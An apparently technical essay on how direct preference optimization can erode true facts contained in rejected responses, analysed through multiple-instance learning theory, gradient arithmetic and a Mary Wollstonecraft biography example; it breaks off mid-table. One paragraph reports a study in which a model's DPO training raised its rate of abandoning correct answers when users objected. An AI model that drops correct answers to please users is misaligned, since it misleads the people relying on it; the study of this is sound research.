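# When penalizing whole rejected responses erodes correct knowledge

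## What does marking a response as rejected tell the model?

A large language model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Developers then adjust its behavior through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and preference optimization, in which it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better and the other worse. A widely used method of preference optimization is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. DPO is still in use, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) both describe a DPO stage after supervised fine-tuning.

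DPO makes the rejected answer less probable relative to the preferred one. But the rejection applies to the whole answer, which may contain many true statements. Training on it may therefore make the model less likely to produce them.

### From tokens to responses

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

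$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. Even when each token is likely, the whole response has a tiny probability. For example, forty tokens with probability 0.8 each give about 0.00013. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log probability in this example is about −8.9.

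A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built such pairs to make model-written biographies more accurate. They sampled ten short biographies per person from a Llama model. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. A biography's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported, and the higher-scoring biography in each pair became the chosen response. *FLAME* (2024) formed its biography pairs in much the same way.

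Suppose the prompt asks for a short biography of the writer Mary Wollstonecraft, and the pair looks like this:

- Rejected: "Mary Wollstonecraft was born in 1759. She wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. She died in Paris. Her daughter Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*."
- Chosen: "She wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*."

The third sentence of the rejected response is false, since Wollstonecraft died in London, but the other three are true. If each sentence counts as one claim, the rejected response scores 75% and the chosen one 100%, although the rejected response has three times as many true statements. The example is more extreme than most real pairs, but the scoring rule of Tian and colleagues permits it.

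### The loss

DPO rests on an assumption about how preferences arise, the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward $r$, and a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model to the ratings and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution to that problem ties the reward to the model's own probabilities: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is a loss that works directly on pairs:

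$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The symbols are:

- $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio of response $y$: its log probability under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, given the same prompt.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts.
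- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the trained model may move from the reference model. Smaller values allow larger moves. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, give about 0.1 as the common setting.

The log-ratio measures how much a response's log-probability has changed since the start of training. At the first step both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's increases.

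Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

$$\rho_\theta(y_l) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

Each token of the rejected response contributes one equally weighted term to the sum. Dutulescu and colleagues write this sum with an adjustable weight on each token and point out that standard DPO sets every weight to 1.

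The loss does not distinguish which tokens in a rejected response become less probable. Suppose the rejected biography has 40 tokens, $\beta$ is 0.1, and training lowers the biography's log-ratio by 10 while the chosen response's log-ratio stays the same. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31. It drops by the same amount whether the whole reduction falls on the single token "Paris", making it about 22,000 times less probable, or is spread evenly, leaving each of the 40 tokens, including those for the birth year and *Frankenstein*, with 78% of its former probability. Where the reduction falls depends on how the gradient acts on individual tokens, which the label does not specify.

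### What "rejected" can mean

In each pair, Tian and colleagues mark the response with the lower share of true claims as rejected. Rejection has a vaguer meaning in most preference data.

In the original DPO recipe, the model writes two answers and a person picks one. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed about 128,000 votes from Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers from two models. They found that voters valued accuracy most, but also cared about style, including length and the use of tables. The average answer in their sample scored 7.5 out of 10 for accuracy and 40% of answers got full marks, so many voters were probably choosing between two answers that were both largely right. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), response length was the feature most strongly associated with people's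 ratings, though the survey had not asked them about length.

AI judges often replace people, and some datasets use no judge at all. Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, has examples of both. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses in 125,000 of the pairs for one Olmo 3 model. In another 125,000, the chosen response came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. The developers' own paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a second dataset, for the family's reasoning models, with 200,000 prompts and responses from the same two Qwen models. The developers filtered the chosen responses but not the rejected ones. "Rejected" there means only that the response came from the weaker model, which is often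 right. It scores 55.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Instella-MoE's developers reused Olmo 3 pairs of this kind.

This kind of label can also teach the model unintended differences between chosen and rejected responses. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% over Olmo 3's DPO stage. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 showed the behavior. When they trained on the pairs from the two Qwen models with the labels swapped, the rate was 0.6%.

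For mathematics and other tasks with definite answers, a program or a known label can determine which response reaches the right result and is chosen, and which does not and is rejected. This usually leaves the reasoning unchecked. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge actions in graphical interfaces from before-and-after images, sorts responses by their final verdict alone and does not score the quality of their reasons separately.

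Rejecting correct material does not necessarily lower a model's benchmark score. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematical solutions, testing all four combinations of right and wrong final answers. All four raised its mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the one where the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. Correct final answers helped somewhat, but most of the benefit came from something else in the pairs. However, a benchmark average would not show whether a few particular facts became harder to elicit from the model.

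The responses may come from the model being trained, other models, or both. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses the reference answer to a question as the chosen response and the model's most frequent wrong answer among 16 samples as the rejected one. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) started from a similar method but did not require the model's own answer to be wrong. An AI judge found that about two thirds of the rejected responses were factually correct on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, and 85% on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time. In most of these pairs, the two responses differed only in style, but plain DPO still lowered the probability of the correct rejected answer.

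### Three ways to lose a fact

In the Wollstonecraft example, the sentence about *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* appears in both responses, so the pair pushes it up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. The true sentences about her birth year and her daughter appear only in the rejected response, so the pair only pushes them down.

Published results are mixed. Tian and colleagues found that training on their Wikipedia-checked pairs led models to make more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones. Yamamoto and Kawahara found that plain DPO cut accuracy on AToKE from 0.885 to 0.738. It helps to specify what a model has lost before comparing such findings, because "lost knowledge" can mean three different things.

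**One exact string becomes less probable.** This may not matter, because the model can still give the same answer in another form. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on single prompts to prefer the answer "Yes" to "No". At the worst point in training, the probability of "Yes" had fallen from 0.99 to 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Among the tokens that became more probable were other forms of the same answer, such as "yes" in lower case and versions with a space in front. In the same way, "Mary Wollstonecraft was born in 1759" could become rarer while "Wollstonecraft, born in 1759" became more common.

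**The model becomes less likely to state the fact in any wording.** The quantity of interest is now the total probability of all responses that state it. If $S_f$ is the set of responses that state fact $f$, this is

$$P(f \mid x) = \sum_{y \in S_f} \pi(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can list every member of $S_f$, but we can sample answers and group them by meaning. Tian and colleagues did this to estimate a model's confidence in a claim. They turned the claim into a question, drew 20 answers and counted equivalent ones together. From here on, "erosion" means a fall in $P(f \mid x)$ that results from penalizing responses containing $f$. Erosion depends on the prompt, so a model might leave the birth year out of short biographies and still give it correctly when asked for it.

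**The fact is gone from the model.** Yamamoto and Kawahara separate this from the previous case by writing the chance of a correct answer as a product:

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] = \Pr[\text{stored}] \times \Pr[\text{stated} \mid \text{stored}]$$

A drop in accuracy could come from either factor. With a correction for rejected responses that were factually right, the same starting model reached 0.982 on AToKE, which suggests that it had the facts before preference training. That result doesn't show whether plain DPO removed some of those facts or only made them harder to elicit. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) raises a related possibility with an edit about Lionel Messi in which the rejected answer is "Rosario, Argentina". Lowering the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario" helps to cut the link between Messi and Argentina, as the edit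 requires, but it may also weaken the link between Rosario and Argentina, which is still true after the edit.

### The response as a bag

Multiple-instance learning is an older body of theory about learning from "bags", sets of items that are labeled only as a whole. In the standard version, a bag is labeled bad if at least one item in it is bad. The rejected biography can be treated as a bag of four parts, three sound and one faulty, with "rejected" as its label. The theory addresses when a learner can identify the faulty parts from many such bags. How well this framing fits depends on how the pairs were made. A biography that loses on its share of true claims must contain at least one claim that the checker judged false, and a solution with a wrong final answer must have gone wrong somewhere, so the standard rule holds for these as far as the checker is reliable. It fits much less well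 for human votes and pairs sorted by model strength, because their rejected responses may contain no faulty part and their chosen responses may contain several.

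## When can whole-response labels reveal which part is wrong?

Multiple-instance learning began with a problem in drug design. Most drugs work by fitting into a cavity on a much larger molecule, so a drug's shape matters. But one molecule can take many shapes, because parts of it rotate around chemical bonds. A laboratory test can show that a molecule binds without showing which shape it binds in. *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) named the problem and compared it to a locksmith's puzzle. Each staff member in an office hands over a key chain with one key that opens the supply room. The locksmith can't try the keys in the door and has to infer from many key chains what shape a supply-room key must have.

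Molecules that don't bind are more informative than those that do, since none of their shapes can fit the cavity. Dietterich and colleagues tested several algorithms on molecules that people had classified as smelling of musk or not. The best algorithm tried to identify the responsible shapes and classified 89% of the molecules correctly. Algorithms that ignored the question of which shape was responsible did very poorly.

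### The standard assumption

A molecule is active if and only if at least one of its shapes binds. More generally, the standard assumption says that a bag has some property if and only if at least one of its instances has it. If $y$ is 1 for "has the property" and 0 for "lacks it", the label of a bag $B$ with $n$ instances is

$$y(B) = \max\{y(x_1), \dots, y(x_n)\}$$

The literature calls bags and instances with the label 1 "positive". Here, a bag is a response, its instances are the response's parts, and the label 1 means "faulty", so a "positive" instance is a faulty part. Under the standard assumption, a judge rejects a response if at least one of its parts is faulty and accepts it otherwise. "Accepted" is stronger than "chosen", which only means that a response beat the other one in its pair.

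Accepting a response gives much more information about its parts than rejecting it does. If a labeler accepts a four-sentence biography, all four sentences are sound. Rejecting it means only that at least one sentence is faulty, which leaves 15 of the 16 possible combinations of sound and faulty sentences.

Learning algorithms don't automatically preserve this asymmetry. Raff (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested five prominent neural-network models for multiple-instance learning on synthetic data and found that none did. They could learn the rule backwards, labeling a bag 1 by default unless some instance counted against it. For responses, that would mean labeling a response faulty unless it contained some reassuring feature.

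### If the parts are independent

The simplest way to label the parts of a response is to give each one the response's label, so that every part of a rejected response counts as faulty. Many of these labels will be wrong, but Blum and Kalai (1998) showed in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* that a learner can cope with the errors if the parts are independent, meaning that each part of each response is a separate random draw from one common pool.

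A faulty part appears only in rejected responses, so its copied label is always right. A sound part gets the wrong label whenever another part of the response is faulty. If a response has $r$ parts and each is sound with probability $p$, a sound part gets the right label with probability $p^{r-1}$. Only sound parts are mislabeled, a pattern known as one-sided noise. They are all mislabeled at the same rate, so no sound part looks worse than another.

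Blum and Kalai proved that any kind of rule learnable despite one-sided random noise is also learnable from such bags. According to *On multiple-instance learning of halfspaces* (Diochnos, Sloan and Turán, 2012), this result covers every kind of rule that researchers know how to learn efficiently from ordinary labeled examples.

The noise gets much worse as responses get longer. If 90% of parts are sound, a sound part gets the right label 73% of the time in a four-part response, 14% in a 20-part response, and 1.6% in a 40-part response.

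Independence also makes it possible to correct for the noise. *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning* (Peng and Zhang, 2019) shows how to estimate a classifier's average error on parts without any part labels. The method first scores the classifier as if every part were faulty, which is wrong for the sound ones. It then calculates a correction from the parts of accepted responses, which are all sound and, under independence, a fair sample of sound parts. Multiplying this correction by $p$ and applying it to the score gives an unbiased estimate. In tests on bags of one to nine images or texts, a classifier trained this way labeled individual items about as well as one trained on their true labels. However, the method requires knowing $p$.

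The claims in a text are generally not independent. A biography of Mary Wollstonecraft is more likely to say that she died in Paris if it mentions her time there.

### Judging responses without understanding their parts

Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, dropped the independence assumption and allowed the parts of a bag to depend on each other in any way. They found that the number of labeled bags a learner needs to predict the labels of new bags grows only with the logarithm of the bag size, so going from 10 parts per response to 1,000 roughly triples the number needed.

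Diochnos and colleagues give a short version of the argument using the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. A class's VC dimension, $d$, is the largest number of items that its rules can label in every possible combination. More flexible classes need more training data.

Take $s$ responses with $r$ parts each. They contain at most $rs$ parts, and a known result called Sauer's lemma says that the rules can label those parts in at most $(ers/d)^d$ ways, where $e$ is about 2.718. The labels of the parts determine the labels of the responses. Labeling the $s$ responses in every possible combination takes $2^s$ different labelings, so

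$$2^s \le \left(\frac{ers}{d}\right)^d$$

The left side grows much faster in $s$ than the right side, which limits $s$, and therefore the VC dimension for whole responses, to the order of $d \log r$. Even with enough data, a good rule can be hard to find. Diochnos and colleagues also proved that finding a halfspace (a rule that splits the space of instances with a flat boundary) that fits a set of labeled bags is NP-complete once bags hold three or more instances.

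Sabato and Tishby's result applies only to whole bags, and they give a counterexample to show why it can't extend to instances in general. Suppose every response contains one sound part and one faulty part, and the judge rejects every response. A learner that always predicts "rejected" is always right about responses but can't tell the sound parts from the faulty ones.

Neural networks have the same gap. Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, proved that success on bags is necessary for success on instances but does not guarantee it. Several popular designs fail their test because they mix information about the whole bag into the features used to judge each instance. A reward model might likewise predict accurately which of two answers a rater will prefer but fail to identify the sentence that made the rater reject the other.

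### The gamma condition

Labels can identify faulty parts without full independence, provided that sound parts sometimes appear in good company. Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, made this precise. Pick a response at random, pick one of its parts at random, and give the part the response's label. For any part $x$, define

$$c(x) = \Pr[\text{response is rejected} \mid \text{the part picked is } x]$$

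Under the standard assumption, $c(x) = 1$ for every faulty part. For a sound part, $c(x)$ depends on its neighbors and can take any value from 0 to 1. The gamma condition requires that there is some fixed number $\gamma > 0$ such that

$$c(x) \le 1 - \gamma \quad \text{for every sound part } x$$

In other words, at least a fraction $\gamma$ of each sound part's appearances must be in accepted responses. Independence is a special case, with $\gamma = p^{r-1}$.

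Doran and Ray illustrate the condition with a learner that has to work out what a spoon is from photographs labeled "contains a spoon" or "contains no spoon". If spoons and forks only appear together, the learner can't tell which one the label refers to. A photograph of a fork without a spoon would show that the label doesn't refer to forks. Earlier authors had proved that learning from bags can be computationally intractable, and Doran and Ray trace that difficulty to cases like this one, where $\gamma = 0$.

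When $\gamma$ is above zero, they prove two main results about instances. The first is that a learner can label parts accurately, with a number of examples on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma}\left(d \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate we are willing to tolerate, $\delta$ is the probability that learning fails, and $d$ is the VC dimension. The learner has to treat the two labels differently. It considers only rules that call every part of every accepted response sound, and among these it picks the rule that flags the most parts of rejected responses. An acceptance counts as proof and a rejection only as a hint. For some classes of rules, this search is NP-hard.

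Second, ranking parts from most to least suspicious needs no special method. An ordinary supervised learner trained on copied labels can estimate $c(x)$. Since $c(x)$ is 1 for faulty parts and at most $1-\gamma$ for sound parts, estimates that are off by less than $\gamma/2$ rank every faulty part above every sound one.

The ranking guarantee requires more data than the guarantee for accurate labels because its bound on the number of examples grows as $1/\gamma^4$. If parts are independent and 90% are sound, going from four parts per response to 20 cuts $\gamma$ from 0.73 to 0.14. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this multiplies the bound for accurate labels by about 5 and the bound for ranking by about 850. These are worst-case guarantees, and far fewer examples may be enough on real data.

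To decide which parts are faulty from a ranking, the learner also needs a cutoff between $1-\gamma$ and 1. A cutoff of $1-\gamma/2$ would work if $\gamma$ were known, but it usually isn't. Doran and Ray leave open how to choose the cutoff without knowing $\gamma$, and conjecture that ordinary supervised methods can't learn accurate labels from bags.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They used 55 data sets on drug activity, images, text and audio, 45 of which had true instance labels for testing. They compared an ordinary support vector machine trained on copied labels with four methods designed for bags. The ordinary method had the best average placing for ranking instances, and for ranking bags it was statistically level with the best of the others. But it did much worse on some data sets. It ranked a random pair of instances with different labels correctly 98% of the time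 on one set of newsgroup texts but only 66% of the time on another, where one of the specialized methods reached 95%.

### Three claims about Wollstonecraft

A small example shows how the gamma condition can fail for text. Suppose a model writes 40 biographies of Wollstonecraft, and a perfectly reliable judge accepts 20 and rejects 20. Three claims appear in them:

| Claim | True? | Rejected biographies | Accepted biographies | $c$ |
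|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: She wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* | Yes | 20 | 20 | 0.5 |
| B: She died in Paris | No | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| C: She lived in Paris during the French Revolution | Yes | 20 | 0 | 1 |

Claim C is true, but in this sample every biography that mentions her life in Paris also gets the place of her death wrong.

The labels show that A is true, because it appears in accepted biographies, and that at least one of B and C is false. But they fit equally well whether B, C or both are false, and another 2,000 biographies with the same pattern would not show which.

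Suppose instead that the judge rejects a biography containing A and B but not C. This proves that B is false, since A is already known to be true, but C could be false too. More rejected responses can help identify a false claim, but only an accepted response can show that a claim is true. If the judge accepted a biography containing C, $c(C)$ would fall from 1 to 20/21, or about 0.95, and with a perfect judge that single case would be enough to show that C is true.

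Rarely stated facts are especially likely to appear only in rejected responses. Suppose a true claim appears in only three of the sampled responses, and each of the other parts independently has a 90% chance of being correct. The chance that all three responses are rejected is about 2% with four parts per response and about 65% with 20.

The example treats the three claims as unrelated symbols, so the learner has only the labels to go on. A real learner could also generalize from similar claims, and a language model may already know from pretraining that Wollstonecraft lived in Paris. The people who build the data may also know more than the labels reveal. Tian and colleagues, for example, had a verdict on each claim in their biographies, but their pairs don't show which claims failed.

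### Preference pairs are comparisons

The standard assumption fits some preference data badly, and the most basic reason is that the labels are relative. The usual definition of a preference pair, which Liu and colleagues give in their survey, doesn't require the chosen response to be free of faults. When a biography with three true claims out of four is chosen over one with two, the chosen response still contains a false claim, so appearing in a chosen response doesn't prove that a claim is true.

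The labels still carry statistical information about the parts. Suppose two biographies have four claims each, each claim independently has a 25% chance of being false, and the biography with fewer false claims is chosen, with a coin flip for ties. A false claim then ends up in the rejected biography 73% of the time, and a true claim 42% of the time. With 20 claims per biography, the figures are about 61% and 46%. False claims are still rejected more often than true ones, but the gap is smaller in longer responses, and no claim has $c = 1$. Doran and Ray's guarantees do not cover this case because they require that faulty parts never appear on the good side.

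The judge may also follow a different rule. Checking whether every step is right can lead to a very different verdict than counting the share of right steps in the same text. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but the chance that all 100 are right is only about 37%.

Sabato and Tishby's result on labeling bags extends to many other rules, including averages, but the learner must know the rule in advance, and raters usually don't state theirs. If raters prefer a certain style, a true sentence in the losing style will have a high $c(x)$. In the Olmo 3 pairs that compare a large model with a small one, $c(x)$ mostly measures how typical a sentence is of the small model.

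DPO's loss combines the claims in a response in a way that is closer to a sum than to the standard assumption. If each claim about Wollstonecraft had a separate score, and a rejected biography with claims A, B and C were paired with a chosen one with only A, the score for A would appear in both totals and cancel. The loss would push B and C down equally, even though C is true. In a real model, tokens share the network's parameters and don't have separate scores, so the effect on each claim depends on the gradients.

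*TokenRatio* (2026) proposes a variant of DPO that applies the preference at every step of generation instead of to the whole response. This resembles Blum and Kalai's copying of labels, but without the independence that justified it. Dutulescu and colleagues instead protect tokens in a rejected response if their gradients align with those of chosen responses, which is a little like the gamma condition.

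### Parts that depend on earlier parts

In a chain of reasoning, a mistake at step 3 can make step 7 wrong even if step 7 follows correctly from step 6, so it is unclear whether step 7 should count as faulty. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by treating the beginnings of a solution as the instances (step 1, steps 1 and 2, steps 1 to 3, and so on). A beginning counts as faulty if it contains any error, so once one beginning is faulty, all the longer ones are too. The standard assumption then holds exactly, as long as solutions with wrong final answers always contain an error and solutions with right ones never do.

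But these instances are far from independent. The last one is the complete solution and determines the label by itself. When Jia, Fang and colleagues applied a standard method that scores a bag by its most suspicious instance, the model quickly learned to score only the complete solution and gave uninformative scores to the earlier instances. The proof for their own method, which spreads the credit over several steps, relies on a condition much like the gamma condition. It requires the odds of finding a sound instance in a faulty bag rather than a fault-free one to stay below a fixed limit.

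Whole-response labels also reveal less about steps farther from the end of the text. Emadi models a chain in which each step blurs the difference between good and bad earlier steps, for example because different starting points can lead to similar places. The final outcome then provides less information about an earlier step, by a constant factor for every step in between. If the factor is 0.9, about 0.5% of the information remains for a step 50 places before the end. Beyond a certain distance, the number of examples needed to assess a step from outcomes alone grows exponentially. Generating several continuations from the same point helps only a little, because their outcomes are correlated.

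A more optimistic result comes from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They assume that each step earns a reward and that the learner sees only the total. The learner finds step rewards whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, and then uses them to predict the average total reward of some policy, meaning a way of choosing steps. With high probability, the error of that prediction is at most on the order of

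$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of labeled trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. The coverage coefficient $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which any combination of situation and step is more frequent under the policy than in the training data. If $\kappa$ is moderate, learning from labels for whole trajectories is statistically no harder than learning from labels for each step, up to factors polynomial in $H$. The result extends to pairwise preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and to DPO.

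This result doesn't guarantee an accurate reward for claim C, because it bounds the error in a policy's total reward, not the error in any single step's reward. If B and C always appear together, the learner can split the penalty between them in any way and still match every total. A wrong split matters only for a policy that states C without B, and no biography in the data does that. If a situation includes all the text so far, $\kappa$ is infinite for such a policy and the bound provides no guarantee.

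Emadi also excludes deep reasoning chains from the optimistic result, because coverage worsens exponentially with the length of the chain. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a case with only two actions and fully predictable transitions in which learning from the total reward still takes more data than learning from each step's reward, purely because the total compresses many rewards into a single number.

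### A classifier is not a text generator

All the multiple-instance theorems above concern learners that classify or rank. If the labels can't separate B from C, a classifier can give both the same score, and a person can treat that score as a reason to check further. DPO trains a model that writes text, and it has no step for identifying which claims the accepted responses clear. It could therefore lower the probability of A, which the labels clear, or barely change the probability of C, which they can't clear.

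The theorems limit what anyone can learn about the parts from labels alone, but they are not enough to predict what DPO does to a model. No published paper appears to derive erosion under DPO from them. Such a proof would also need to show how lowering the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others that state the same facts.

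## Which correct tokens does the penalty reach?

The gradient of the loss has one number per parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent trains the model by moving every parameter a little in the opposite direction at each step. Writing DPO's gradient as a sum over tokens shows which terms are large and which cancel.

### Every rejected token gets the same multiplier

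For a single pair, call the difference between the two log-ratios the margin, $m = \rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)$. The loss is then $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. Since the derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, the chain rule gives $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ times the gradient of $m$. The reference model is frozen, so it drops out. What remains is a sum over tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\lambda\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

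$$\lambda=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the same for every token in a response. In the rejected biography of Mary Wollstonecraft, it applies equally to the false "Paris" and the true "1759". *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method whose effective learning rate varies from token to token.

The multiplier shrinks during training as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, it starts at 0.05, falls to 0.027 at a margin of 10, and is below 0.005 at a margin of 30. Rafailov and colleagues consider this decrease essential because a simpler loss without it could make the model degenerate.

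### What cancels

Suppose the two responses differ in only one word:

- Rejected: "Wollstonecraft was born in 1759. She died in Paris. Her daughter wrote *Frankenstein*."
- Chosen: "Wollstonecraft was born in 1759. She died in London. Her daughter wrote *Frankenstein*."

Up to "died in", both responses have the same tokens in the same context, so their gradients are equal and opposite and cancel exactly. The birth year is one of these tokens, so it contributes nothing to the update from this pair.

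The sentence about *Frankenstein* also appears in both responses, but after different text. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of its log probability in the chosen and rejected contexts. Looking only at these two terms, a small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes its log probability in the rejected context by about

$$\eta\lambda\big(\langle g_l, g_w\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g_l, g_w\rangle$ measures how much raising the sentence's probability in one context also raises it in the other. If the two gradients have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, a tenth of the penalty remains. If they are orthogonal, the full penalty remains. The gradients are probably very similar when the contexts differ by one word, but they might not be when the contexts differ by a paragraph.

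Matching words between the chosen and rejected responses is a poor way to identify which tokens in the rejected response are correct. Dutulescu and colleagues give an arithmetic example in which the wrong number in the rejected response, a 2, also appears in the chosen response, where it is correct and plays a different role, so they compare gradients instead.

If a fact appears only in the rejected response, like the birth year in the first Wollstonecraft example, nothing in the pair offsets the penalty on it.

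Other pairs may still offset the penalty. If a fact appears in similar contexts across many pairs, the net push on it depends roughly on how often it appears in chosen responses minus how often it appears in rejected ones. In the earlier calculation with four claims per biography, a true claim appeared in the rejected biography only 42% of the time, so the average true claim would get a net upward push. But a true claim that appears only in rejected biographies, like the one about Wollstonecraft's life in Paris, would only be pushed down.

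### Confident facts move slowly at first

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The derivative of $\log p_i$ is $1-p_i$ with respect to the token's own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to the logit of any other token $j$. Penalizing a token therefore lowers its own logit in proportion to $1-p_i$ and raises the other logits in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. Those probabilities sum to $1-p_i$, so the absolute values of the derivatives sum to $2(1-p_i)$, as Dutulescu and colleagues note.

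A token with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01 on its own logit, while a token with probability 0.6 gets a push of 0.4, 40 times as much. The push grows as a token loses probability, approaching 1 as the probability nears 0.

The probability of a confidently known fact therefore falls slowly at first and then suddenly. If only two continuations compete, the multiplier stays fixed and the penalty arrives in many small steps, lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.5 takes about 110 times as much total penalty as lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5. About nine tenths of that penalty goes into lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9.

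In practice, the multiplier may shrink before a confident fact reaches the steep part. All tokens share one margin, and a token's log probability can fall without limit, so a single faulty token can supply most of the margin. If the log probability of "Paris" falls quickly, the multiplier shrinks before the penalty does much damage to the rest of the biography.

In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 correct only the undesirable parts of losing responses, trained on the resulting pairs, and tracked the probability of the tokens that differed. The first token of a wrong passage usually had a low probability, and the following tokens had much higher ones. The penalty therefore pushes hardest on the token where the error begins. In the rejected answer "Rosario, Argentina" about Lionel Messi, "Argentina"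 is probably very likely after "Rosario", which somewhat protects the true link between the two at first.

Correct statements also contain tokens that are vulnerable to the penalty. For example, the token that picks one birth year from several plausible ones is more vulnerable than the grammatical words around it.

### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to 1, so lowering one token's probability raises the total probability of the others. Suppose a model is completing "Her daughter Mary Shelley wrote", and each title is one token. *Frankenstein* has probability 0.70, *Dracula* (by Bram Stoker) has 0.25, and *The Last Man* (also by Shelley) has 0.05. The rejected response contains *Frankenstein*.

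With a step size of 1 on the logits, the penalty changes them by −0.30, +0.25 and +0.05. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its change gives 0.519, 0.321 and 0.053. These sum to 0.892, and dividing by that sum gives about 0.58, 0.36 and 0.06. *Dracula* gains 11 percentage points and *The Last Man* gains 1. Repeating the step gives:

| Steps | *Frankenstein* (true, penalized) | *Dracula* (false) | *The Last Man* (true) |
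|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.581 | 0.360 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.398 | 0.537 | 0.065 |
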